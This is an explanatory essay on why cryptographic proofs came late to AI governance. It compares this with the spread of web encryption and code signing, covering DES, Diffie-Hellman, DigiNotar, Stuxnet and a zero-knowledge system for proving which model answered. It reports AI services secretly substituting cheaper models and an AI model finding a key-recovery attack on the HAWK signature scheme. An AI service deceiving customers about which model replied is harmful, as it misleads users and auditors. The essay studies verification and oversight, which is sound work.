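# Why Cryptography Reached AI Governance Decades After Cybersecurity

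## What cryptography guarantees and what AI governance asks

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret and to let people check where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. Most people rely on it many times a day without noticing. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the server exchange a few messages that let the browser tell that the server belongs to the bank and not to an impostor, as O'Reilly's *High Performance Browser Networking* explains. The exchange takes about one round trip between the two machines. That can mean tens of milliseconds even for a site with servers near its visitors, and about a third of a second for a machine in Australia, according to the blog post *Is your TLS resuming* (2024).

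Someone who sends a question to an AI service usually has no such check on which model replied. The customer sees only a model's name and some text. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways the company could save money unnoticed, such as running a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, cutting down the reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests that use only the text are weak against subtle substitutions.

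It is unknown how often official providers do this, but there is some evidence that unofficial resellers do. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models, and found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic, so a failed test is evidence of substitution but not proof.

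By the 1980s, cryptographers had most of the ideas needed to close this gap. Serious proposals to apply them to AI systems date mostly from the late 2010s, and prototypes that work on large models from the mid-2020s.

### The basic tools

Security engineers distinguish several goals in protecting data. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it, and integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* takes these definitions from the US standards agency NIST. Authentication establishes who is at the other end. The browser's check on the bank is authentication, and the encrypted session that follows adds confidentiality and integrity. Cryptographers also have a formal definition of successful encryption, which is roughly that an eavesdropper cannot tell which of two messages a scrambled text hides.

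A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it has the same length whether the file contains one sentence or hundreds of billions of numbers. Hashes are useful, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026), because it is extremely difficult to find a second message with the same hash and infeasible to recover the message from its hash. So if an AI company gives an inspector the hash of a model in January and the model itself in June, the inspector can recompute the hash and check whether the file is the same.

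A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a certain key. Alice computes the hash of her message and transforms it with a secret key. Bob uses her matching public key to recover the hash, then compares it with one he computes from the message himself. If the two match, the message came from Alice and nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show whether the message is true. An AI company could sign every reply with the words "this came from our best model" even when it didn't. Song dismisses such receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

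A commitment fixes a secret in advance. Suppose Alice wants to prove after an election that she predicted the winner, without announcing her prediction beforehand. She joins the candidate's name to a long random number, publishes the hash of the two together, and reveals both after the vote. She cannot swap in another name, because she would need a second input with the same hash. The random number stops people from hashing each candidate's name until one matches. An AI company can commit in much the same way to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes, and keep them secret.

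Zero-knowledge proofs, the least intuitive of these tools, let a prover convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Bob is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. Alice claims that they differ. Bob puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Alice whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. After twenty right answers, Bob is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Practical systems use algebra on committed data instead of balls, so that a person can prove, for example, that they have enough money for a purchase without showing their balance.

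A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof in one short message, which anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the prover. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, that checking such a proof typically takes much less work than repeating the computation.

Attestation provides a similar assurance through hardware. A chip issues a signed report of which software it is running, and a verifier appraises the report against a policy. *RFC 9334*, which sets out a general design for this, gives the example of a bank whose computers rely on the verifier's result and refuse to do business with any machine not known to be in a good state. This depends on trusting the chip's maker to have designed it well and protected its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of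 over 100 researchers and engineers that it held with the Center for AI Safety, makes the same point and adds that current chips offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

Good cryptography alone does not make a system secure. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that an attacker who cannot decrypt an intercepted message will try to read it before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it.

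### What people want to know about an AI system

AI governance means the laws, international agreements, technical standards and company rules on how people build and use AI, and the means of checking and enforcing them. Cryptography is relevant to the checking. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that parents can usually see whether a child has brushed its teeth, but a government checking whether a rival is keeping an arms control agreement has to work with information that may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. He thinks AI is closer to arms control, because both companies and states have strong reasons to hide what they are doing.

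Regulators, auditors and customers want answers to four main questions, and these run from facts about a file to predictions about conduct.

The question of which model is running is at the factual end, because a hash can identify a file exactly. The answer matters to auditors as well as customers. An auditor who tested a model last month needs to know whether the company is still serving that model or a modified version to which the test results no longer apply. Somebody still has to define "the model". Song's version of the claim covers the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions that the company puts before the user's message, and the rule for choosing each word, because a change to any of these can change the response.

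How a company trained the model is also a matter of fact, but it concerns a long and expensive process that has already finished. A government might want to know how much computing power the training used, or whether the training data included certain material. Some of the claims governments would most like to check are negative, for instance that a company carried out no other training run in secret. A proof covers only the computation the prover chooses to put forward, so it cannot show on its own that no other training run took place.

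In principle, a company can prove that its model passed a test, because a score is the result of running a known procedure on two sets of data, the model and the test questions. Harack points out that the tester may have secrets too. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who sees the questions early can train the model to pass them. Both sides therefore need privacy. A score also covers only the questions in the test, so it doesn't show what the model does elsewhere.

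How a model will behave is a prediction, so there is no file to hash. Allen and colleagues use the example of a person who wants a self-driving car to stop at stop signs. A proof can establish that the car's computer ran a particular program on particular camera images and that the output was "stop". It cannot establish that the program captures what the person wanted. Harack is less careful about this distinction. He writes that developers could credibly demonstrate that their models "will not lie to customers and regulators" in their written reasoning. The methods he describes could show that an agreed check, run on an agreed set of transcripts, found no lies. That would be useful, but it is much weaker than showing that the models will not lie.

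### Protecting a system and proving a claim about it

AI companies need ordinary cybersecurity. Encryption helps them protect their model weights from theft and customer records that they must keep private. Here the company is the party that needs protection, and the adversary is someone trying to get in.

Proving a claim to an outsider reverses the roles, because the company is now the party that might cheat. Song's analysis assumes that the provider is "fully malicious" and holds all the weights, keys and user data. Defences against intruders don't address that threat, and a company could guard its model perfectly while a regulator learned nothing about it. Good security even makes the regulator's job harder in one way, since the obvious way to check a model is to inspect it, and the company has excellent reasons not to allow that. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are attractive here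 because they let a regulator check claims about a model without seeing it.

People confuse protecting data with proving claims partly because one product can do both. Confidential computing runs code in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A hospital might use it to hide patient records from the cloud company whose machines it rents. Adding attestation lets an outsider learn which program ran on the records. According to Harack, industry built confidential computing for commercial purposes, and its value for governance is a by-product. He considers it good enough to start with for commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a serious effort by the United States or China to break it. Proofs of which model replied also serve both uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that developers want them to defend against insiders who tamper with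 a model in service.

Methods for proving claims about AI models came late. AI companies could take encryption and access control ready-made from the rest of the software industry, but customers and regulators had nothing comparable for checking those claims.

### Five explanations of the delay

The delay is partly due to companies renting out access to large language models only since around 2020. Nobody could have asked for a proof about one before then. But governments and banks had been using software to make decisions about people for decades, and the cryptographic tools already existed. Five explanations for the rest of the delay are worth testing.

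1. There was no rule to check. A proof needs a definite claim, and for a long time no law or agreement on AI contained one. If this is the main reason, proofs should turn up soon after rules that call for them. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic sees its own proof system as a possible aid to regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models, which puts the technology ahead of the rule.

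2. No outsider was entitled to a proof, or willing to pay for one. Developers generally let outside evaluators put questions to a model and read the replies, Harack writes, and do not let them inspect the weights or the training data. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes a similar problem with privacy technology: the firms that would have to pay for it gain nothing from adopting it. That observation concerns customer data and may not carry over to AI, where some developers have reasons of their own to want proofs.

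3. Proofs cost too much. The bank's server proves its identity with a little arithmetic, while a large language model performs billions of operations for every word. As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. That judgement lasted about nine months, until Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves which model wrote a reply at roughly 72 times the normal computing cost, and more under heavy load, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

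4. Few people knew both fields. Zero-knowledge proofs are "math heavy and counterintuitive to most people", in the words of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, which expects trouble in getting policymakers to trust them. The organisers of the workshop in May 2026 were advertising research grants, a summer programme and help with founding new organisations, so they evidently thought the field short of people. A shortage of this kind is hard to tell apart from a shortage of money, because researchers tend to go where there are jobs.

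5. Nobody had a formula for the property that people wanted. A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough for a check to return yes or no. "This file has this hash" is a specification, and "this model is honest" is not one yet. This explanation differs from the others in that cheaper proofs, new laws and more cryptographers could all arrive and leave the obstacle standing. It predicts steady progress on the identity of models and very little on their conduct.

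All five explanations can be true at once, and they probably reinforce one another. Engineers have little reason to make proofs more efficient while nobody is asking for them, and a legislator who hears that proofs take far too much computation has little reason to write a rule that depends on one. This makes it hard to tell how much each explanation contributed. The most informative cases are those in which one obstacle was missing. For example, hashes and signatures have required almost no computation for decades, so wherever they would have been enough and nobody used them, computation cannot be the reason.

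### Timeline

Thirty-two years separate the invention of zero-knowledge proofs from the proposal of 2017 to use them on automated decisions.

- 1976: Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography.
- 1977: The US government adopts the Data Encryption Standard for civilian use.
- 1985: Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduce zero-knowledge proofs.
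- 1995: Netscape releases SSL, a protocol for encrypting web traffic.
- 1996: Microsoft introduces Authenticode, a system of signatures for downloaded software.
- 2014: Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston publish a zero-knowledge method for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead.
- 2017: Joshua Kroll and colleagues propose commitments and zero-knowledge proofs as a check on automated decisions.
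- 2023: Yonadav Shavit sets out a scheme for checking whether large training runs keep to agreed rules.
- February 2024: Tobin South and colleagues publish a way to prove a model's test score with zkSNARKs.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with a duty to mark AI-generated content that applies later.
- November 2026: Anthropic releases FlashProve, on the 2nd of the month according to Infobae.

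## How encryption became the default on the web

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea behind web encryption in 1976, before the web existed, but most web pages were still sent unencrypted in 2015. This history is a useful comparison for AI because it is mostly complete, so readers can see which obstacles were overcome and what happened afterwards. It also begins with a government that knew what it wanted to buy, which AI governance has mostly lacked.

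### A standard cipher

In the early 1970s several American firms were developing encryption equipment, but their products were expensive and incompatible with one another. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001) quotes a patent application in which one of these firms, Atalla, complained that every shop and filling station would need card readers that cost too much. Banks had the clearest need for encryption, because a cash machine has to send a customer's details to a central computer over a telephone line that somebody could tap.

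In May 1973 the US government's standards agency, now called NIST, publicly asked for a cipher to protect the government's sensitive but unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, assessed the entries and found none suitable. NIST asked again in August 1974, and IBM had a design that passed. IBM agreed to let anyone use it royalty-free. After inviting comments and holding two workshops, NIST adopted the cipher in November 1976 and published it in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

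DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. *Public-Key Cryptography* (Nechvatal, 1991) describes the rounds with a pair of equations. In each round, the right half becomes the new left half, and the old left half is combined with a scrambled mixture of the old right half and some bits from the key to make the new right half. The receiver uses the same key to undo the rounds in reverse order. NIST published the whole procedure, so the security depends on keeping the key secret.

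The NSA had changed part of the DES design without explaining why, and eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* recalls an outcry among the few people paying attention. In the 1990s outsiders learned that the changes strengthened DES against an attack that academics had not yet discovered when it was designed. But the short key was a real weakness. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another. NIST was already looking for a replacement, and in 2001 it adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which most web traffic uses today.

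DES was published less than four years after the first request, and customers were already waiting for it. Banks adopted it quickly. By the early 1990s, the two main American systems for large payments used it to protect messages worth one to two trillion dollars a day. Leech and Chinworth estimated the benefit to American banks at 58 to 145 times what the government had spent on the programme. The estimate is rough. It assumes that industry would have needed another three to six years to agree on a cipher by itself, and it relies on published figures on banks' costs because an attempt to survey manufacturers failed.

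### Agreeing on a secret in public

DES requires both sides to have the same key, which someone has to deliver. Nechvatal calls couriers costly, inefficient and not really secure. A shop also cannot send a courier to every potential customer the way a bank can to each of its branches.

Diffie and Hellman found a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime number p = 23 and the base g = 5. They do all their arithmetic modulo 23, meaning they divide each result by 23 and keep the remainder.

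1. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends Bob the 8.
2. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He computes 5¹⁵, which leaves a remainder of 19, and sends Alice the 19.
3. Alice raises 19 to the power of her secret, 6, and gets 2.
4. Bob raises 8 to the power of his secret, 15, and also gets 2.

They reach the same number because both computed 5 to the power 6 × 15, only in a different order. They can now use 2 to make a key. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2.

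With numbers this small, the eavesdropper can try 5¹, 5², 5³ and so on, and she reaches 8 on the sixth attempt. A real system might use a prime of 2,048 bits, which has 617 digits. Alice's work grows slowly with the size of the numbers because she can square repeatedly. To raise 5 to the power 15, for instance, she squares to get 5², 5⁴ and 5⁸, then multiplies 5⁸ × 5⁴ × 5² × 5. Even an exponent of 2,048 bits takes her at most about 4,000 multiplications. The eavesdropper has to work backwards from the remainder to the exponent, and there are around 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible exponents. Mathematicians know faster methods than trying them all, but none that would finish in a useful time on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and a large enough quantum computer could find the exponent quickly.

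In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, a public-key system that can both encrypt and sign. Alice multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the product 33 together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. Alice raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, and again takes the remainder, which is 4. She calculated the 7 from her two primes. Anyone else would have to factor the product first, which is easy for 33 but infeasible for a well-chosen number of 600 digits. To sign a message, Alice applies the secret exponent, and anyone can check the result with the public one. Software publishers later signed their programs this way, and arms-control engineers used similar signatures to protect readings from sensors on another country's territory.

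Both methods are much slower than DES. Nechvatal advised using public-key cryptography to establish a key and a conventional cipher to encrypt the bulk of the data, which is how web connections still work.

### What counts as breaking a cipher

Nechvatal gives an example of how a cipher can fail while its key stays safe. Suppose Alice uses RSA with the exponent 3 and a product of two very large primes. To encrypt a message, she cubes it, divides by the product and sends the remainder. An eavesdropper who intercepts the number 8 can conclude that the message was 2, since 2³ = 8 and dividing such a small number by the product leaves it unchanged. She hasn't factored the product, and she couldn't read most other messages. Whether she has broken the cipher depends on what it was supposed to do, and cryptographers in the 1970s had not agreed on that.

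Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one in 1982, in the form of a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker picks any two messages of equal length.
3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who guesses at random which of two messages was encrypted is right half the time. Her advantage is the amount by which her chance of being right exceeds one half. A cipher is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that, as keys get longer, shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length. The attacker chooses both messages, so the definition covers yes-or-no answers and bank balances as well as long letters.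 If she could learn anything useful about messages from their encrypted form, she could choose two that differ in that respect and tell which one was encrypted.

The attacker wins this game against plain RSA every time. She picks 2 and 3, encrypts both with the public key, and sees which result matches the one from the referee. Any cipher that always turns the same message into the same text has this problem, so secure public-key encryption has to use fresh random numbers each time. Goldwasser and Micali designed a cipher that did so and proved that anyone who could win the game against it could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians had long found hard. Most security proofs since then have had the same form. They tie a cipher's security to a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, but they don't show that the cipher is unbreakable.

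The choice of game also matters. Nechvatal describes a toy cipher that multiplies each message by 5 and keeps the remainder after division by a secret number. Someone who sees only encrypted messages learns little, but someone who also knows that 12 became 3 and 16 became 4 can work out that the secret number is 19. Nechvatal wrote that cryptographers often considered the strongest attacker to be one who chooses messages for encryption, one after another. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed why web servers needed to withstand a stronger attacker. He sent a server about a million altered messages, watched which ones produced an error, and used the pattern to work out the contents of a session encrypted with RSA. Cryptographers had already defined a harder game in which the attacker can ask for decryptions of other messages, and engineers took it more seriously after Bleichenbacher's attack.

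Because cryptographers agree on what counts as failure, strangers can attack each other's designs and settle who is right. NIST now chooses standards by publishing candidates and inviting everyone to break them. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, was recently broken this way. In the security game for signatures, the attacker usually tries to produce a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed, and recovering the secret key is the most complete way to do it.

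HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's keys. HAWK depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid, a way of moving it so that it lands exactly on itself. They hadn't determined whether such a symmetry could feasibly be found in HAWK's lattice. The model found one in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in lattices. One copy of the model had considered and rejected the main idea before a second copy got it to work.

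For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It runs in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain the strength their designers had claimed, which would make HAWK much less appealing. No deployed system used HAWK. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the designers withdrew it from NIST's process.

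*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a claim in HAWK's specification that the scheme met a set of additional security properties. Several of the games that define these properties let the attacker register a public key of their choice, and HAWK's reference software barely checked such keys. The designers had specified which games they expected HAWK to withstand, so Dao could identify exactly which claim was false.

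Anyone can check the attack on HAWK-256 by generating a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. Anthropic's other result was harder to confirm. The model improved the best attack of its type on a weakened form of AES by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack needs far too much computation to run. Two researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in the method, which the model had found in a week. They at least knew what they were trying to confirm, whereas no one has yet defined a comparable game for honesty in a language model.

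### Export controls

For most of this period the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and intelligence and police agencies opposed relaxing the rules because they wanted to keep reading other people's messages. When Netscape added encryption to its web browser in the mid-1990s, it made a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a session encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days on spare computers.

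Software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, and civil-liberties groups went to court. The government moved commercial encryption off the list of munitions in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies sell strong encryption to ordinary customers in most countries after a single review.

Websites kept supporting the weak versions for years. "Imperfect Forward Secrecy," the 2015 paper that described the Logjam attack, reported that about 8% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular would still agree to a Diffie–Hellman exchange with a 512-bit prime, a size left over from the export rules. After a week of preparation for a given prime, an attacker could recover the secret from an exchange in about a minute. This is the same search the eavesdropper made in the example with 23, but with a prime that was once large enough to prevent it.

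Export controls made encryption weaker and more complicated, especially outside the United States. But they can't account for most of the delay in encrypting the web, because most web pages were still unencrypted fifteen years after the controls were relaxed.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar breach

Netscape released its SSL protocol in 1995, mainly so that people could safely enter credit card numbers on websites. Its successor, TLS, does the same job today, and web addresses that use it begin with "https".

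A Diffie–Hellman exchange alone gives Alice no way to verify who is at the other end. An attacker who controls the network can agree on one key with Alice and another with Bob, then pass messages between them and read everything. SSL and TLS deal with this using certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a web address. Certificates are issued by companies and other organizations called certificate authorities after the applicant shows that it controls the address, as Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) explains. The browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

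The system therefore depends on those authorities. One of them was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and created more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's addresses. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The people affected saw the usual sign of a secure connection while a stranger could read their email. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and didn't tell the public. It came to light at the end of August, when an Iranian user asked about a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

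The signatures on the false certificates were valid, so the mathematics had worked as designed. The weak point was the organisation that issued them, one of many that browsers accepted, each of which could vouch for any site. Google later required authorities to record new certificates in public logs for Chrome to accept them. The logs don't prevent false certificates, but they let the owner of a web address discover one they didn't request.

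Even an honest certificate authority does not vouch for the honesty of a site. A fraudster who registers an address that resembles a bank's name controls that address, so he can get a real certificate for it, and his victims' connection to him will be encrypted. Many people took the padlock in the browser as a sign that a site was trustworthy. Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood what it meant. People could similarly mistake proof of which model wrote a reply for a sign that the reply is trustworthy.

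### From the checkout page to every page

For its first fifteen years or so, web encryption mostly protected payments and logins. Shops wanted it because customers were nervous about their card numbers, and from 2004 the card companies required it for sending card details over the internet. News sites, forums and search engines usually did not use it.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened in 2015, says websites were slow to adopt encryption because getting a certificate was usually a complicated manual job and often expensive, and many site owners weren't convinced they needed one. Computing power had already stopped being a serious obstacle. When Google turned on encryption for all Gmail users in 2010, it reported that encryption took less than 1% of the processor time on the machines that handled the connections.

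Several events then made the risk harder to ignore. Firesheep, a free browser add-on released in 2010, let anybody in a café take over the Facebook accounts of strangers on the same wireless network. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much unencrypted traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. In 2014 Google started ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and in 2015 the US government ordered its agencies to encrypt their public websites.

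Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automatic. A program on the web server proves that it controls the address, then fetches and renews the certificate, so the owner needs little technical knowledge. The service issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018, according to figures quoted by Willison (2025). It now serves more than 700 million websites, according to its director (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*). Donors and corporate sponsors fund it, including Google, which Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* lists as a Platinum sponsor in 2017.

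In Google's measurements, encrypted connections carried 30 to 45% of the pages that people opened in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99% by about 2020, according to Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*. The share has hardly moved since. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to home routers and office networks, which cannot easily get certificates. Excluding those, the figure in October 2025 was between 97 and 99% or a little more, depending on the type of computer. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the most recent figure, taken in July 2026 from the data of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large part of the world's web traffic. It puts the encrypted share at 98.6% of requests made by people, and at about 87% in China. Cloudflare's figure counts requests and Google's counts pages, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

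On 21 October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks every user for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site. The old "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. In 2015 such a prompt would have appeared too often for users to tolerate, but nearly 95% of desktop users now go a week without seeing one, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

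| Milestone | Year | Years since Diffie and Hellman |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman publish their idea | 1976 | 0 |
| Netscape brings SSL to the public | 1995 | 19 |
| More than half of pages opened in desktop Chrome use encryption | 2016 | 40 |
| The share in Chrome reaches about 95% | about 2020 | 44 |
| Chrome asks before any unencrypted connection to a public site | 2026 | 50 |

The figure for 2016 comes from Google (2016). On these dates, the lag from invention to first mass use was 19 years, and the lag to default use was about 44. The first number somewhat overstates the delay, since the public had no web to encrypt until 1991. Encryption arrived within about four years of that, and spreading it from online shops to the rest of the web took another 25.

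Of the five explanations for the delay in AI, the lack of anyone willing to pay fits those 25 years best. Visitors suffered when someone spied on them, but the site's owner had to buy and install the certificate. Banks and shops paid because they stood to lose money themselves. Most other sites switched after Let's Encrypt had made certificates free and removed most of the work, and Google had given them a reason to do the rest. The law did little to compel them. Google and the other browser makers could set their own rule because nearly every visitor used one of their browsers. It's hard to say how much each change contributed, since free certificates, Snowden's leaks and pressure from browser makers all came within about five years.

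A website and its visitor both want to keep third parties out, so encryption serves them both once somebody has paid for it. The comparison with AI is limited because the company that has to supply a proof about an AI model is also the party under suspicion. Cheap proofs may therefore spread more slowly than cheap certificates did, unless customers or regulators insist on them.

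## Signed software: proof of origin without proof of good behaviour

Software publishers also use certificates, so that a computer can tell who made a program before running it. But a harmful program can have a valid signature, just as a fraudster's website can have a valid certificate. Security engineers dealt with this weakness for years before anyone asked the equivalent question about an AI model. Two well-documented attacks show how a harmful program can end up with a valid signature.

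### How a publisher signs a program

In *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990), Omura suggested treating a software package as a long message that its producer signs. A computer could check the signature on each new program before running it, and recheck old programs from time to time in case a virus had altered them. Microsoft's Authenticode brought signatures to downloaded Windows software in 1996.

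1. The publisher gets a certificate, in which a certificate authority links the publisher's name to its public key.
2. The publisher computes the hash of the finished program.
3. It signs the hash with its secret key and attaches the signature and the certificate to the file.
4. The user's computer hashes the file it has received.
5. The computer uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature against that hash. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

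If anyone changes even one byte of the program after the publisher signs it, the hash in step 4 will be different and the check will fail. According to NIST (2018), a successful check assures the recipient that the code came from whoever signed it and that nobody modified it in transit. ND-ISAC's *Code Signing* (2024), a guide from an American defence-industry group, goes further, claiming that signing proves to the operating system that "no malicious actor has tampered with the implementation", but this is true only of tampering after step 3.

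Code signing takes little computation. Omura described a smart card chip that would do the main calculation in about two seconds, and the user's computer has even less work to do. Even so, NIST noted in 2018 that code signing was not yet ubiquitous. It is most common where the maker of an operating system requires it. For example, 64-bit Windows has required signatures on drivers, the programs that control hardware, since Windows Vista. As with web encryption, a few companies that controlled what users could run or open could set a rule for everybody else.

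Omura's scheme also needs a protected part of the computer to check signatures, and he assumed that nothing could bypass it. That is a big assumption, because a virus that can switch off the check can run without a signature.

### Measured boot

When a computer starts, it runs its firmware first, then a loader, then the core of the operating system. An attacker who alters one of these early programs can make every later check pass. To counter this, measured boot uses a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, to record what ran, so that another computer can inspect the record.

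The chip contains registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend them, using a formula that TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source firmware, gives as follows:

new value = H(old value || hash of next stage)

H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining two values end to end. Each stage hashes the next stage and extends the register before handing over control.

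A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose H takes the remainder after division by 97, and the register starts at 00. The firmware hashes the loader and gets 41, so the register becomes H(0041) = 41. The loader then hashes the operating system and gets 58, so the register becomes H(4158) = 84. Now suppose an attacker alters the loader, changing its hash to 42. The firmware records the 42 before the altered loader runs. If the loader then records the operating system correctly, the register ends at H(4258) = 87, and a checker who expects 84 will notice.

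The altered loader could report a false hash for the operating system, since it takes that measurement. With this toy function, it could report 55 instead of 58 and bring the register back to 84. Finding such a false value is infeasible with a real hash function. But the scheme still depends on the firmware that takes the first measurement, because no earlier program checks it.

A remote checker sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its register values, using a key that only it can use. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The machine also sends a log of everything it measured. The checker recomputes the registers from the log, confirms that they match the signed values, and compares each entry with a list of known hashes. These logs can be long, and an example in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, from a single computer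 running Ubuntu Linux, has 136 entries that went into the registers. AI chips that issue signed reports on their software work similarly.

For most software, the publisher supplies the checker's list of good hashes. If the publisher releases a harmful version by mistake, the list will include that version's hash.

### Stuxnet: valid signatures from stolen keys

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), its purpose was to reprogram industrial control systems, such as those that run power plants and gas pipelines, and to hide the changes from the operators.

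The earliest version of the worm that researchers knew of in 2010 dated from June 2009 and had an unsigned driver. A timeline in lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin shows a signed driver by 25 January 2010. Its signature was valid and belonged to Realtek, a large Taiwanese maker of computer parts. An antivirus company in Belarus reported the worm in June 2010. The certificate authority VeriSign revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, nearly six months after the date of the signed driver.

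The next day, researchers at the antivirus company ESET found another driver with a valid signature, this time from JMicron (*Win32/Stuxnet Signed Binaries*, 2010). They noted that JMicron and Realtek, whose signature was on the first driver, had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, Taiwan. They later matched the certificate to one on JMicron's genuine drivers and concluded that somebody had stolen it (*A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568*, 2010). A certificate is public, so the thieves must have had the matching secret key. VeriSign revoked that certificate too.

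The attackers had the keys, so they didn't need to forge a signature in the cryptographic sense. A computer that checked their drivers got the same result as it would have for genuine ones, so the signatures were wrong even about who had made the files.

Revocation was a weak remedy. An analyst writing for Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, had thought that revoking Realtek's certificate wasn't feasible because an enormous amount of legitimate Realtek software would stop working, but VeriSign revoked it anyway. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* explains that the harmful driver still loaded without any warning. Revocation only stopped the thieves from signing anything new.

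### SolarWinds: a true signature on a harmful update

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 the company sent customers updates containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in.

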